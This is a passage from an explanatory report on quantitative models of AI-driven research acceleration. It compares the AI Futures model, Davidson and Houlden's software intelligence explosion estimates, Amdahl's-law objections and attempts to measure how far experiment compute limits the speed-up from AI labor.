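| Taste of a top researcher relative to the median | 3.7 | 4 to 4.35 in mid-2026 estimates |
| Doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute | 0.25 | About 0.29 to 0.38 with mid-2026 settings |

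The value 15 is the midpoint of the 90% interval on a logarithmic scale of the gain over the normal rate. It determines the weight on labor. When C is infinite, the labor term disappears from the equation for X, leaving (1−α)^(1/ρ), and setting this equal to 15 gives an α of 0.34. The same equation then gives 0.36 for a tenfold compute cut, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed for AI 2027.

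Even large coding speedups yield gains well below the ceiling of 15. With these central values, coding ten times as fast only doubles the output of experiments, coding 100 times as fast raises it 3.5-fold, and coding 1,000 times as fast raises it 5.2-fold. Coding speed grows with the square root of coding labor, so the 1,000-fold speedup would take a million times as much labor. At the bottom of the interval, even unlimited coding labor would at most double the pace of research.

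In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding 100 times as fast would give a progress multiplier of 5. The group's new equations lower that to 3.5. The difference is larger at earlier stages. For the start of 2026, the new model's median estimate was that AI had multiplied coding labor by about 1.8 but the speed of research as a whole by only 1.1.

With Lifland's parameters, the central date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. He attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI help before that milestone, partly because the old timelines model did not account for ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improved. About one more year comes from treating experiment compute as an input, which the old model did not do.

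### Research taste as a separate channel

In the equation for S, taste multiplies the whole output of experiments, while coding labor is only one of two inputs to that output, so better taste can raise progress after extra coding labor has almost stopped helping. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month and its programmers already keep the chips busy. More programmers would add few experiments. But if better taste raised the number of experiments that lead to an improvement from two to ten, the company would make five times as many improvements with the same chips.

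The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among researchers. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. A company's taste is the average over its researchers, which is 1.09 for this distribution. A company whose whole staff had the taste of a 99.9th-percentile researcher would therefore progress 3.4 times as fast as an ordinary one. An ordinary company would have to code about 90 times as fast to get the same gain from coding alone.

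As AI improves, it replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds. The company's average taste rises slowly at first, because the AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's choices. After that, it depends on how quickly the AI's own taste improves. In the median case, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the AI's taste by 1.19, so four doublings roughly double it.

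Improvements in taste can keep research accelerating on their own only if they outweigh β, the rate at which progress gets harder. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further progress harder by 0.315 doublings, but the better taste of the resulting AI offsets only 0.25 doublings. So in the median case, without extra coding or compute, each doubling of the multiplier takes about 20% longer than the one before. The parameters are uncertain, however, and in 38% of simulations each doubling came faster than the last.

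In mid-2026 the group moved closer to that second outcome. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than Lifland had thought. He raised his estimate of the taste gap between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4, and the slope that governs how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. Brendan Halstead, another modeler, chose 4.35 and 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept a gap of about 4 and a slope of 3. If the rest of the model kept its December values, Lifland's estimates would still leave taste gains just short of β, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's would put them above it. Seemingly small differences in these estimates therefore determine whether research in the model accelerates without more coding or compute.

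Nobody has measured taste well enough to settle this. The estimates of the gap between top and median researchers come from surveys of about a dozen people or fewer. Applying the model to AI beyond the human range also requires assuming that each further standard deviation is worth as much as the last. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would then get about 45 times as much from each experiment, subject to the model's upper limit on taste, and no existing researcher is close enough to that level to test the assumption. Researchers also acquire taste by running experiments and seeing the results. If AI has to do the same, a shortage of compute could also slow the improvement of taste, and the model would overstate how separate the two channels are. However, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary P-Zero results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' taste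 on tasks with checkable answers. This suggests that AI is already near the level at which taste would start to matter, at least on that kind of task.

### Changes to the model in 2026

The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to predict the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. A time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this makes the forecast far too sensitive, because changing the assumption about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The objection is about when AI will supply a given amount of coding labor, not how that labor converts into progress.

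The mid-2026 version can instead start from direct estimates of how much AI multiplies coding labor. Kokotajlo's median for the present was 2x, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. Under the December equations, doubling coding labor speeds up research by about 12%. In the full model's median case, coding labor is 32 times the human level when the automated coder arrives. By the same equations, this makes research about 1.7 times as fast, before any gain in taste. That is well below the multiplier of 5 in AI 2027 for the superhuman coder, though an automated coder is a weaker milestone.

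The group also began to simulate the training of each new leading model. A company has to train a new model before a better algorithm can improve its AI. Earlier versions left out this delay, and including it made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

### Greenblatt's figure of 8

Greenblatt wrote in the Redwood Research post that, as he understands it, overall AI progress doubles in the AI Futures model when the serial labor multiplier is about 8. Under his own rule, it doubles at 5.3. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as he assumes, a multiplier of 8 corresponds to a labor exponent of 0.44 in the fixed-power formula, which is lower than his 0.55 but well within the range he finds plausible.

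With the December central values, making only coding eight times as fast gives an S of 1.9, and reaching the 2.5 needed to double overall progress would take coding about 23 times as fast. Greenblatt's figure of 8 is lower because his multiplier speeds up everything the staff do. Researchers who think eight times as fast have more time to choose each experiment and study its results, which the model would count as better taste. If this made each experiment about a third more valuable, a multiplier of 8 would be enough. That seems a modest gain for eight times the thinking, so his figure is reasonable for a true serial multiplier. But it would greatly overstate progress at a company whose AI mainly helped with code.

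### The objection from Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only some of its steps get faster. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast, because that tenth still takes as long as before. Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025) applies this rule to the AI 2027 forecast. It argues that AI would have to be good at almost all of the many kinds of work involved in building a better model before research could go 25 or 250 times as fast.

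Newman made the argument more concrete in *When Decades Become Days*, an essay in his newsletter Second Thoughts. Engineers at AI companies spend much of their time on work other than coding, so automating even 80% of what they do would take an AI with much broader skills than a good coder has. Even if a company did automate 80%, the remaining 20% would limit the labor multiplier to 5, and progress would speed up by less than that because it also needs compute and data. With a labor exponent of 0.55, for example, a labor multiplier of 5 makes algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast.

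Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection in their forecast. Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work at each step is fixed, but they argue that choosing better experiments changes that amount. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up. By Amdahl's law, research could go at most twice as fast. But if AI chose experiments so well that the company learned four times as much from each one, the company would need only a quarter as many for the same progress, and research would go at least four times as fast. In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Kokotajlo added that the analysis already accounted for bottlenecks, though he stressed how uncertain it was.

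Part of the dispute was about the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. The forecast defines it as an AI that does the whole job of the best human researchers 30 times faster, so unautomated human work can't slow it down. Newman acknowledged in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* that he had misunderstood this milestone. He still found the very high multipliers hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong.

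AI 2027's reply works for AI with excellent research taste, but it is weak for the superhuman coder, whose defining skill is carrying out experiments. The slow steps in those experiments remain, and the value of 5 depended on guesses about how far a company could work around them. The AI Futures Model gives a smaller speed-up than Amdahl's law would. If a process can go at most 15 times as fast, then under Amdahl's law it goes 6.3 times as fast when everything except the fixed part speeds up tenfold. The model has the same ceiling of 15, but it gives a speed-up of only 2 when coding is ten times as fast.

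## Davidson's estimates of the speed-up from automated research

Tom Davidson has twice modeled how research labor converts into progress. In 2023, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he simulated AI taking over the economy's tasks a few at a time. In 2025, he and Thomas Houlden published a simpler model with the research organization Forethought, which starts when AI can do all of an AI company's research. Their central estimate is that multiplying research labor by 900 would make algorithms improve about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024.

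### The 2023 takeoff model

In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020 or, when estimating the automation of research, by its share of research. He counted AI as able to do a task if companies could profitably incorporate it into their work within a year.

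In the model, AI can do more research tasks as more effective compute goes into the largest training run, and people move to the tasks that remain. A CES function combines the work of people and AI with computing power and other capital into research input. A Jones equation turns that input into more efficient algorithms, which raise the effective compute of the next training run. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has similar functions for chip design and for the production of goods and services, so AI can also speed up the supply of chips.

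Davidson measured the joint output of people and AI by the number of remote workers needed to make the same progress without any AI developed after 2020. If AI doubles this number, its parallel labor multiplier is 2.

The results depended most on two very uncertain parameters. The first was the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, which Davidson put at 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. The second was how much less compute it would take to train AI that can do 20% of those tasks. In one of his examples, this gap is six orders of magnitude, and spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency grow at continuous rates of 30%, 40% and 40% a year. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year and crosses the gap in about 13 years. An algorithmic progress multiplier of 2 throughout would raise the total rate to 150% and shorten the crossing to about nine years.

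Epoch AI programmed the full model and published it as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers can enter their own parameters. With Davidson's parameters, the median time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it was 3.6 years, and the median date for reaching 100% was 2045. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), updating the model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

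### The 2025 model and its parameters

Davidson and Daniel Eth set partial automation aside in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They started with AI that can do every task in AI research and asked whether it could keep accelerating progress without any more chips. A few months later, Davidson and Houlden estimated how fast that progress would be, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model is the Jones equation with a fixed-power function for research effort:

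dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · (L^α · K^(1−α))^λ, with L proportional to A

Experiment compute, K, stays constant. Labor, L, grows in step with A because AI now does the research, and better software gives the company more or better AI researchers on the same chips. A has a slightly different meaning here, since it doubles with any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure. This is shorter than the six-month doubling time they give for training efficiency because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, which they consider more valuable than extra copies.

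They ran the model many times with parameters drawn at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, relative to software progress in 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Combined exponent on parallel labor, αλ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

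The initial speed-up is the jump in the pace of progress when the company puts its automated researchers to work. After that, the pace rises if the returns to research, r, are above 1 and falls if they are below 1. With αλ at 0.3 and r at 1.2, each doubling of software at first takes about 3% less time than the one before. With r at 0.4, each doubling takes 37% more time, and with r at 3.6, it takes 14% less. Davidson and Houlden started from a measured r of 1.4 for image-recognition software and adjusted it, largely by judgment, to a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump, which follows almost directly from that range because 58% of it, on a logarithmic scale, lies above 1.

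The distance to the limits is how far software can improve before no better algorithm exists. As a rough illustration, Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train. A human brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning, so AI could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient just by learning as efficiently as people do. They widen this to a range of two to six orders of magnitude, and add four to ten more for improvements on the brain, such as better training data and learning rules that biology can't implement. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as a year of progress. In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limits.

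This parameter has the weakest support. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a critic asked why better data should make learning up to 300 times as efficient, rather than three million times. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range. When he raised the upper limit by six orders of magnitude, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed.

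### From 900 times the labor to a multiplier of 8

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labor. They could have chosen any multiple from 10 to 100,000, because AI will pass through all these levels as it improves, but a rough calculation suggests that 900 is reasonable. If an AI researcher needs as much computing power as a human brain, chips that together perform 10^21 operations a second could run a million AI researchers. A company with 1,000 human researchers would then have about 1,000 AI researchers for each human one.

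The discount for duplicated effort, λ, applies only to the extra copies. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.6, so 30 times as many copies count as 30^0.6, or 7.7, times the labor, while the extra speed keeps its full factor of 30. Together the copies and the speed are worth as much as researchers who think 231 times as fast. Because experiment compute doesn't grow, this figure is then raised to the power α, which they set at 0.5:

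S = (30^0.6 × 30)^0.5 ≈ 15

| Step | Multiplier that remains | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of each researcher, thinking 30 times as fast | 900 | Definition |
| Discount for duplicated effort (λ = 0.6) | 231 | Judgment |
| Discount for fixed experiment compute (α = 0.5) | 15 | Judgment |
| Reduction to be conservative | 8 | Judgment |

S depends heavily on how the labor is divided between copies and speed. It would be 7.7 if the company ran 900 copies of each researcher at human speed, and 30 if it ran one copy of each 900 times as fast.

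Nobody has measured any of the discounts, and Davidson and Houlden write that they know of no good evidence for λ. Its effect is limited because it applies only to the number of copies. S would range from 5.5, if the extra copies were useless and only the faster thinking helped, to 30, if the copies duplicated no work.

They also assume the value of α. AI companies' budgets are compatible with values from about 0.2 to 0.6, which would put S between 3 and 26. That range is nearly as wide as the 2 to 32 that Davidson and Houlden use for the initial speed-up.

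Changing either of two further assumptions could lower the result. The fixed-power function has an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, with equal weights on labor and compute, S could not exceed 2. The model also assumes that running the AI researchers takes no compute away from experiments. If the company had to use half its experiment chips to run them, the multiplier of 15 would fall to about 11.

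### Checking the result against other estimates

Davidson and Houlden compared their formula with several other estimates, most of which come from the research behind AI 2027.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers' direct estimates | 10 |
| The same researchers' estimates of separate effects, multiplied | 28 |
| AI 2027's calculation from a cut in compute | 21 |
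| AI 2027's list of gains, superhuman coder | 5 |
| AI 2027's list of gains, superhuman AI researcher | 417 |
| Fixed-power formula | 15 |

The AI in the Forethought model is as capable as an average researcher at the company. Davidson and Houlden think it is probably closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its superhuman AI researcher, so the estimate of 417 has little relevance to it. The other estimates lie between 5 and 28.

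The closest match is with the 21, the product of AI 2027's factors of 7 for thinking faster and 3 for having more workers. The corresponding factors in the fixed-power formula are 5.5 and 2.8. But Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 7 by adjusting their poll's result downward. With the poll's own figure, the product would be about 42.

The agreement is also less impressive because two of the estimates came from only five people. The critic on LessWrong made this point, and worried that a long paper with equations and simulations would make readers overestimate the evidence. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, which makes it easy to see how each guess affects the result. That is a good defense of using the model to calculate results from given inputs, but it doesn't make the inputs more reliable.

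The final reduction, from 15 to a median of 8, puts the initial speed-up below every estimate in the table except the 5. Davidson and Houlden make this reduction because they expect weaker AI systems to have already sped up research and used up some of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives.

Their initial speed-up is measured against the pace of 2020–2024, while the algorithmic progress multiplier, S, is measured against the company's own pace without AI at the same moment, so the two aren't quite the same. If ideas have become harder to find since 2020–2024, a company could have an S of 15 and still progress only eight times as fast as companies did then.

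With their median β of 0.25, this would take 3.7 doublings of software, or about 11 months at the recent pace, if staff and chips didn't grow. Both probably would, offsetting part of the slowdown. The 8 is therefore a cautious estimate of how fast progress would look from outside, and their formula implies a higher value of S.

### Why fixed compute still leaves a large multiplier

Davidson expects abundant labor to let a company with a fixed stock of chips progress several times as fast, because it would use the chips better. The gains would largely be the ones Kokotajlo and Lifland listed for the superhuman coder.

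Chips also become more productive as algorithms improve. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If an experiment needs half the compute to give the same result, the company can run twice as many such experiments on the same hardware. This gain comes after the first improvements, so it does more to sustain a speed-up than to increase it initially.

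Davidson and Houlden point to recent progress as further evidence. They think the most important experiments are nearly as large as the training runs of the best current models. If so, companies can't run many more of these experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving quickly. They also argue that post-training research depends less on large experiments.

This is some evidence that progress doesn't need a growing number of large experiments. It is much weaker evidence about whether 900 times the labor could get eight or 15 times the progress from the same number of large experiments, because no company has ever had nearly that much labor relative to its chips.

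### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute. With compute fixed, all progress must come from software, so three years of AI progress at the recent rate takes six years' worth of software progress. An initial eightfold speed-up in software progress therefore makes overall AI progress four times as fast.

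The next table shows what this means at the two ends of their range. The times assume that progress stays at its initial pace, and the last column assumes that training compute keeps growing at its recent rate.

| Initial speed-up | Pace of AI progress, compute fixed | Time for three years of progress | Pace if training compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1x | 3 years | 1.5x |
| 8 | 4x | 9 months | 4.5x |
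| 32 | 16x | about 10 weeks | 16.5x |

At the low end, automated research only makes up for the missing growth in compute, so AI improves no faster than before. In the full model, doubling the initial speed-up halves the time for all later progress. With the other parameters at their medians, progress accelerates slightly at first and slows later, so the model's times are close to those in the table.

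Across all the simulations, the model gave these chances:

| AI progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The 57% depends mainly on the range that Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial speed-up. Software has to improve six times as fast to fit three years of progress into one at a constant pace, and 60% of the range from 2 to 32 lies above 6 on a logarithmic scale. A range from 1 to 8 would give a much lower figure. Fitting three years into four months would take a constant speed-up of 18, and only about a fifth of the range is that high, so the model's 41% depends much more on progress accelerating after the initial jump than the 57% does.

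Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. One accounts for the time needed to train each new generation of AI. When progress speeds up, the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training, typically one extra doubling for every five. Including training time changed the results by no more than about two percentage points.

The other change lets AI speed up research gradually over five years, starting from a boost of 10%. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. But the simulation also began with less advanced software, so Davidson and Houlden assumed higher returns to research and more room for improvement before software reaches its limits. Davidson explained on LessWrong that these assumptions caused the increase, and that a gradual start makes the takeoff slower when the parameters are unchanged.

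All these figures leave out growth in compute after full automation, as well as any pauses for people to check the AI's work or make sure it is safe. Even without such pauses, the model gives only about a 20% chance of faster progress than AI 2027's median forecast, by Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation.

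## Whether experiment compute limits the speed-up

Davidson and Houlden's formula puts no upper limit on how much adding labor can speed up algorithmic progress. With their labor exponent of 0.5, every tenfold increase in labor makes progress about three times as fast, even if a company's supply of chips never grows. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere doubt that labor can keep helping for so long, because testing each new idea requires compute.

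### The case for a compute bottleneck

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a network or its training will help. They find out by training one model with the change and one without it, which takes chips that are already scarce. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the March 2024 interviews with five AI company researchers that Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on for AI 2027. One of the five mentioned a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, and therefore expected no enormous gain from extra labor.

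A large AI workforce could still get more out of the same chips at first, by avoiding failed runs and designing better experiments. But these gains run out once every experiment is about as good as it can be, and after that more labor only adds to the experiments waiting to run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down.

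Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which also quotes a quantitative version from researchers at Epoch AI. They note that labor and capital are complements in many industries, and cite a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval that puts the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, at 0.7 in US manufacturing. If AI research were similar, they argue, self-improving software would stall before it became even ten times as efficient. They say they know of no good estimate for AI research itself. Tadepalli, whose model leaves out experiment compute, also accepts that it could be a strong complement to labor.

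### The ceiling on the progress multiplier

The CES function shows how much a given σ would limit S. Suppose labor and experiment compute both equal 1 before AI arrives, so that research effort is also 1. AI then raises labor to U while compute stays at 1. With λ set to 1, the algorithmic progress multiplier is

S = [(1−α) + α · U^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is positive, U^ρ grows with U and S has no limit. If ρ is negative, U^ρ shrinks towards zero as U rises. The labor term disappears, and S approaches a ceiling:

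S_max = (1−α)^(1/ρ)

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes S = 1/[(1−α) + α/U]. This is Amdahl's law, with labor as the part that speeds up and compute as the part that doesn't. A higher σ raises the ceiling because extra labor can make up for more of the missing compute. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at a σ of 0.5 and about 5 at the manufacturing value of 0.7.

The ceiling also depends heavily on α. When ρ is −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83, the ceiling is 6 if α is 0.3, 32 if α is 0.5 and over 400 if α is 0.7. σ alone therefore doesn't determine how far research could speed up, and company budgets are consistent with an α anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.6.

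A ceiling on S may also not matter if AI would have to multiply labor by a very large factor to get near it. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, S reaches half its ceiling of 5.7 when AI has multiplied labor by 17. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32, and S reaches half of it when AI has multiplied labor by about 14,000.

### Models without a trade-off between labor and compute

Some forecasters avoid having to choose σ. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that experiment compute is the only input to research:

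dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · K^λ

This model has no labor term, so α is zero and S equals 1 however much AI multiplies the staff's work. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. The growth of AI's time horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth halves progress. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033. If compute kept growing at its past rate, AI would reach that level in 2029.

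They call the assumption contestable and say they made it mainly because it is plausible and keeps the model simple. In an appendix, they add human labor to the equation and find that the forecast stays the same if staff and compute grow at similar rates. The past trend can't be used to test the assumption because staff and compute have both grown exponentially, so a model in which labor matters a great deal can fit the record about as well as one in which it doesn't matter at all.

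*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the world economy, measures research by the money that goes into it. With its default values, the growth rate of software efficiency is

θ · A^(−0.32) · M^0.14

where M is annual spending on software research. The 0.14 is the product of two numbers. One is 0.4, an estimate of the returns to labor in the development of Stockfish, a chess program. The other is 0.35, which accounts for research labor growing more slowly than research spending. Doubling the money speeds up software progress by only 10%.

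*GATE* doesn't divide spending into labor and compute, so it has no σ between them and no place to enter a labor multiplier. Its research funding also depends on economic output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, note that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than about 1,000%, so they consider a software intelligence explosion, as usually imagined, impossible in it. That conclusion follows from how the model funds research, so it isn't evidence that experiments need more chips.

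*GATE* contains a parameter ρ, with a default value of −0.65, but it describes how easily one kind of work in the economy can replace another. If AI did all the world's accounting, for example, ρ would help determine how much a shortage of nurses still limited output. Anyone who used this value for labor and compute in AI research would get a ceiling of 2.9 with equal weights, and might wrongly attribute that result to Epoch AI.

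### Estimating substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research from company data. When compute gets cheaper relative to labor, a company buys much more compute per employee if the two are close substitutes. If they are strong complements, compute per employee barely changes, because extra chips are of little use without extra people.

As in the estimate of α from budgets, they assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of inputs. The price of each input is then proportional to the research effort that one more unit adds. Dividing the condition for labor by the one for compute gives, for a CES function,

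w/p = [α/(1−α)] · (K/L)^(1/σ)

where w is the cost of labor and p the cost of compute. Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

σ is the slope of a graph of compute per employee against the ratio of wages to the price of compute, with both on logarithmic scales. For example, if that ratio rises 10% and a company responds by using about 20% more compute per employee, σ is about 2.

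Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The observations cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The companies publish few of the necessary figures, so Whitfill and Wu had to piece them together.

| Quantity | Main source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Headcounts from PitchBook | Includes staff who do no research |
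| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models | Repeats the previous year's value if a company released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | Applies a ratio for OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, job postings, salary websites | Many values are rough estimates |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used | The exact mix of chips is a guess |

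The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, labor and compute are strong substitutes, and S has no ceiling.

But this version ignores the growth of AI models. A test that was informative in 2016 may be far too small to show what works in a model of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version in which research depends on labor and on the number of experiments near the size of the best current models:

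E = x · K/T

T is the compute that the company uses for training, and x measures how well researchers can learn from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. With E in place of K in the CES function, the equation to estimate becomes

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for data errors. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs labor and frontier experiments in fixed proportions, so extra labor alone adds nothing.

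### Why the result flips

Both versions use the same prices, headcounts and compute. They differ in how they define what a company buys when it pays for chips.

Suppose that over some years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company increases its compute per employee 100-fold. If raw compute is the input, a tenfold change in relative prices led to a 100-fold change in the ratio of compute to employees, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's training runs also grew 100-fold, so each frontier experiment uses 100 times as much compute. With compute at a tenth of the price, each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the company can run the same number per employee as before. The ratio of experiments to employees didn't change despite the tenfold rise in the relative price of an experiment, so σ is 0 if frontier experiments are the input.

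AI companies spent a growing share of their money on compute while its price fell, which suggests that they were substituting it for labor. But if they were really buying frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive, the growing share suggests that they couldn't easily replace those experiments with labor.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
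|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar. That holds for frontier experiments, but the estimate for raw compute falls just below 1 when compute prices are calculated the other way. The standard error is about 0.1, so the estimate is consistent with the fixed-power function that Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden use.

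The estimate for frontier experiments uses less information than it appears to. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute everywhere, so the number of frontier experiments a company could run is constant by assumption. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out, so the estimate of σ depends only on whether headcounts moved with relative prices once training compute is held constant. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed much.

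The paper's estimates of research compute are also doubtful. One critic calculated that its method implies OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute across 2023 and 2024, but the company reportedly spent $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An error of the same proportion every year wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, because it would change only the constant term, but an error that grew over time would.

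The raw compute estimate of 2.58 doesn't account for better algorithms, which made experiments cheaper by more than chip prices indicate. If algorithms and prices both changed steadily, correcting for this would move the estimate closer to 1, but not below it.

More data of the same kind would help only a little. Wages rose, compute got cheaper and training runs grew at all four companies over the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of prices from the effects of other changes. More productive researchers could also have raised both wages and the compute available to each employee. Whitfill and Wu tried to rule this out by using local wages for skilled workers to predict what AI companies had to pay, but in the version with frontier experiments, local wages narrowly miss the usual statistical threshold for a strong enough predictor.

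They lean towards the version with frontier experiments, because adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed σ if raw compute were the right input. But they say in their 2025 paper that it isn't obvious which version is correct. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including both of them, called the findings inconclusive.

### What AI researchers expected

In interviews, Forethought asked researchers to directly estimate the effect of 900 times the labor. In the scenario they considered, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had additional chips to run the AI workers. Their answers therefore don't show what would happen at a company with a fixed stock of chips.

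| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x over three years' worth of progress, 2x to 2.5x over ten, 3x over thirty |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x over five years' worth |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly much more | 20x over sixty years' worth |
| 4 | 10x | 10x over three years' worth, about 3x over ten |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x over three years' worth, 5x to 10x over ten |

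Most of them named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint, and none expected close to 900 times the progress. Forethought summarizes their estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. If half of AI progress comes from algorithms, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the ends of that range correspond to algorithmic progress multipliers (S) of 3 and 39. With equal weights on labor and compute, 900 times the labor gives an S of 3 if σ is about 0.6, and an S of 39 if σ is slightly above 1. The estimates of five people who knew the work well therefore imply anything from a ceiling on S of about 3 to no ceiling.

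The five researchers disagreed most about how much a company could gain by dividing its people and chips better between projects. Researcher 5 expected this to make a whole project 5% faster, while Researcher 3 expected a project to run 10 to 100 times as fast, though with great uncertainty. They also disagreed about the gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale. Researcher 1 expected this to make the experimental part of a project 5% faster, and Researcher 3 expected that part to run ten times as fast. Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress, so a broader sample might well have given lower figures.

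### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers can miss a good idea if they test it only in small experiments. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Anson Ho of Epoch AI makes the same point about training models to reason. Small experiments can also make a bad idea seem good. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

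Larger training runs can also increase the benefit of an idea that researchers already have. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the size of the run. In Ho's breakdown of their results, most of the gain comes from the Transformer and the later correction of the balance between model size and training data. When the results are extrapolated to runs of 10^23 operations, all the improvements together reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000, and the many smaller innovations account for little of that reduction.

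This is a different bottleneck from a shortage of experiments. Even a company with unlimited experiment compute would lose part of its measured algorithmic progress if its training runs stopped growing. Suppose that only a share q of this progress responds to research effort and the rest comes from larger runs. Then

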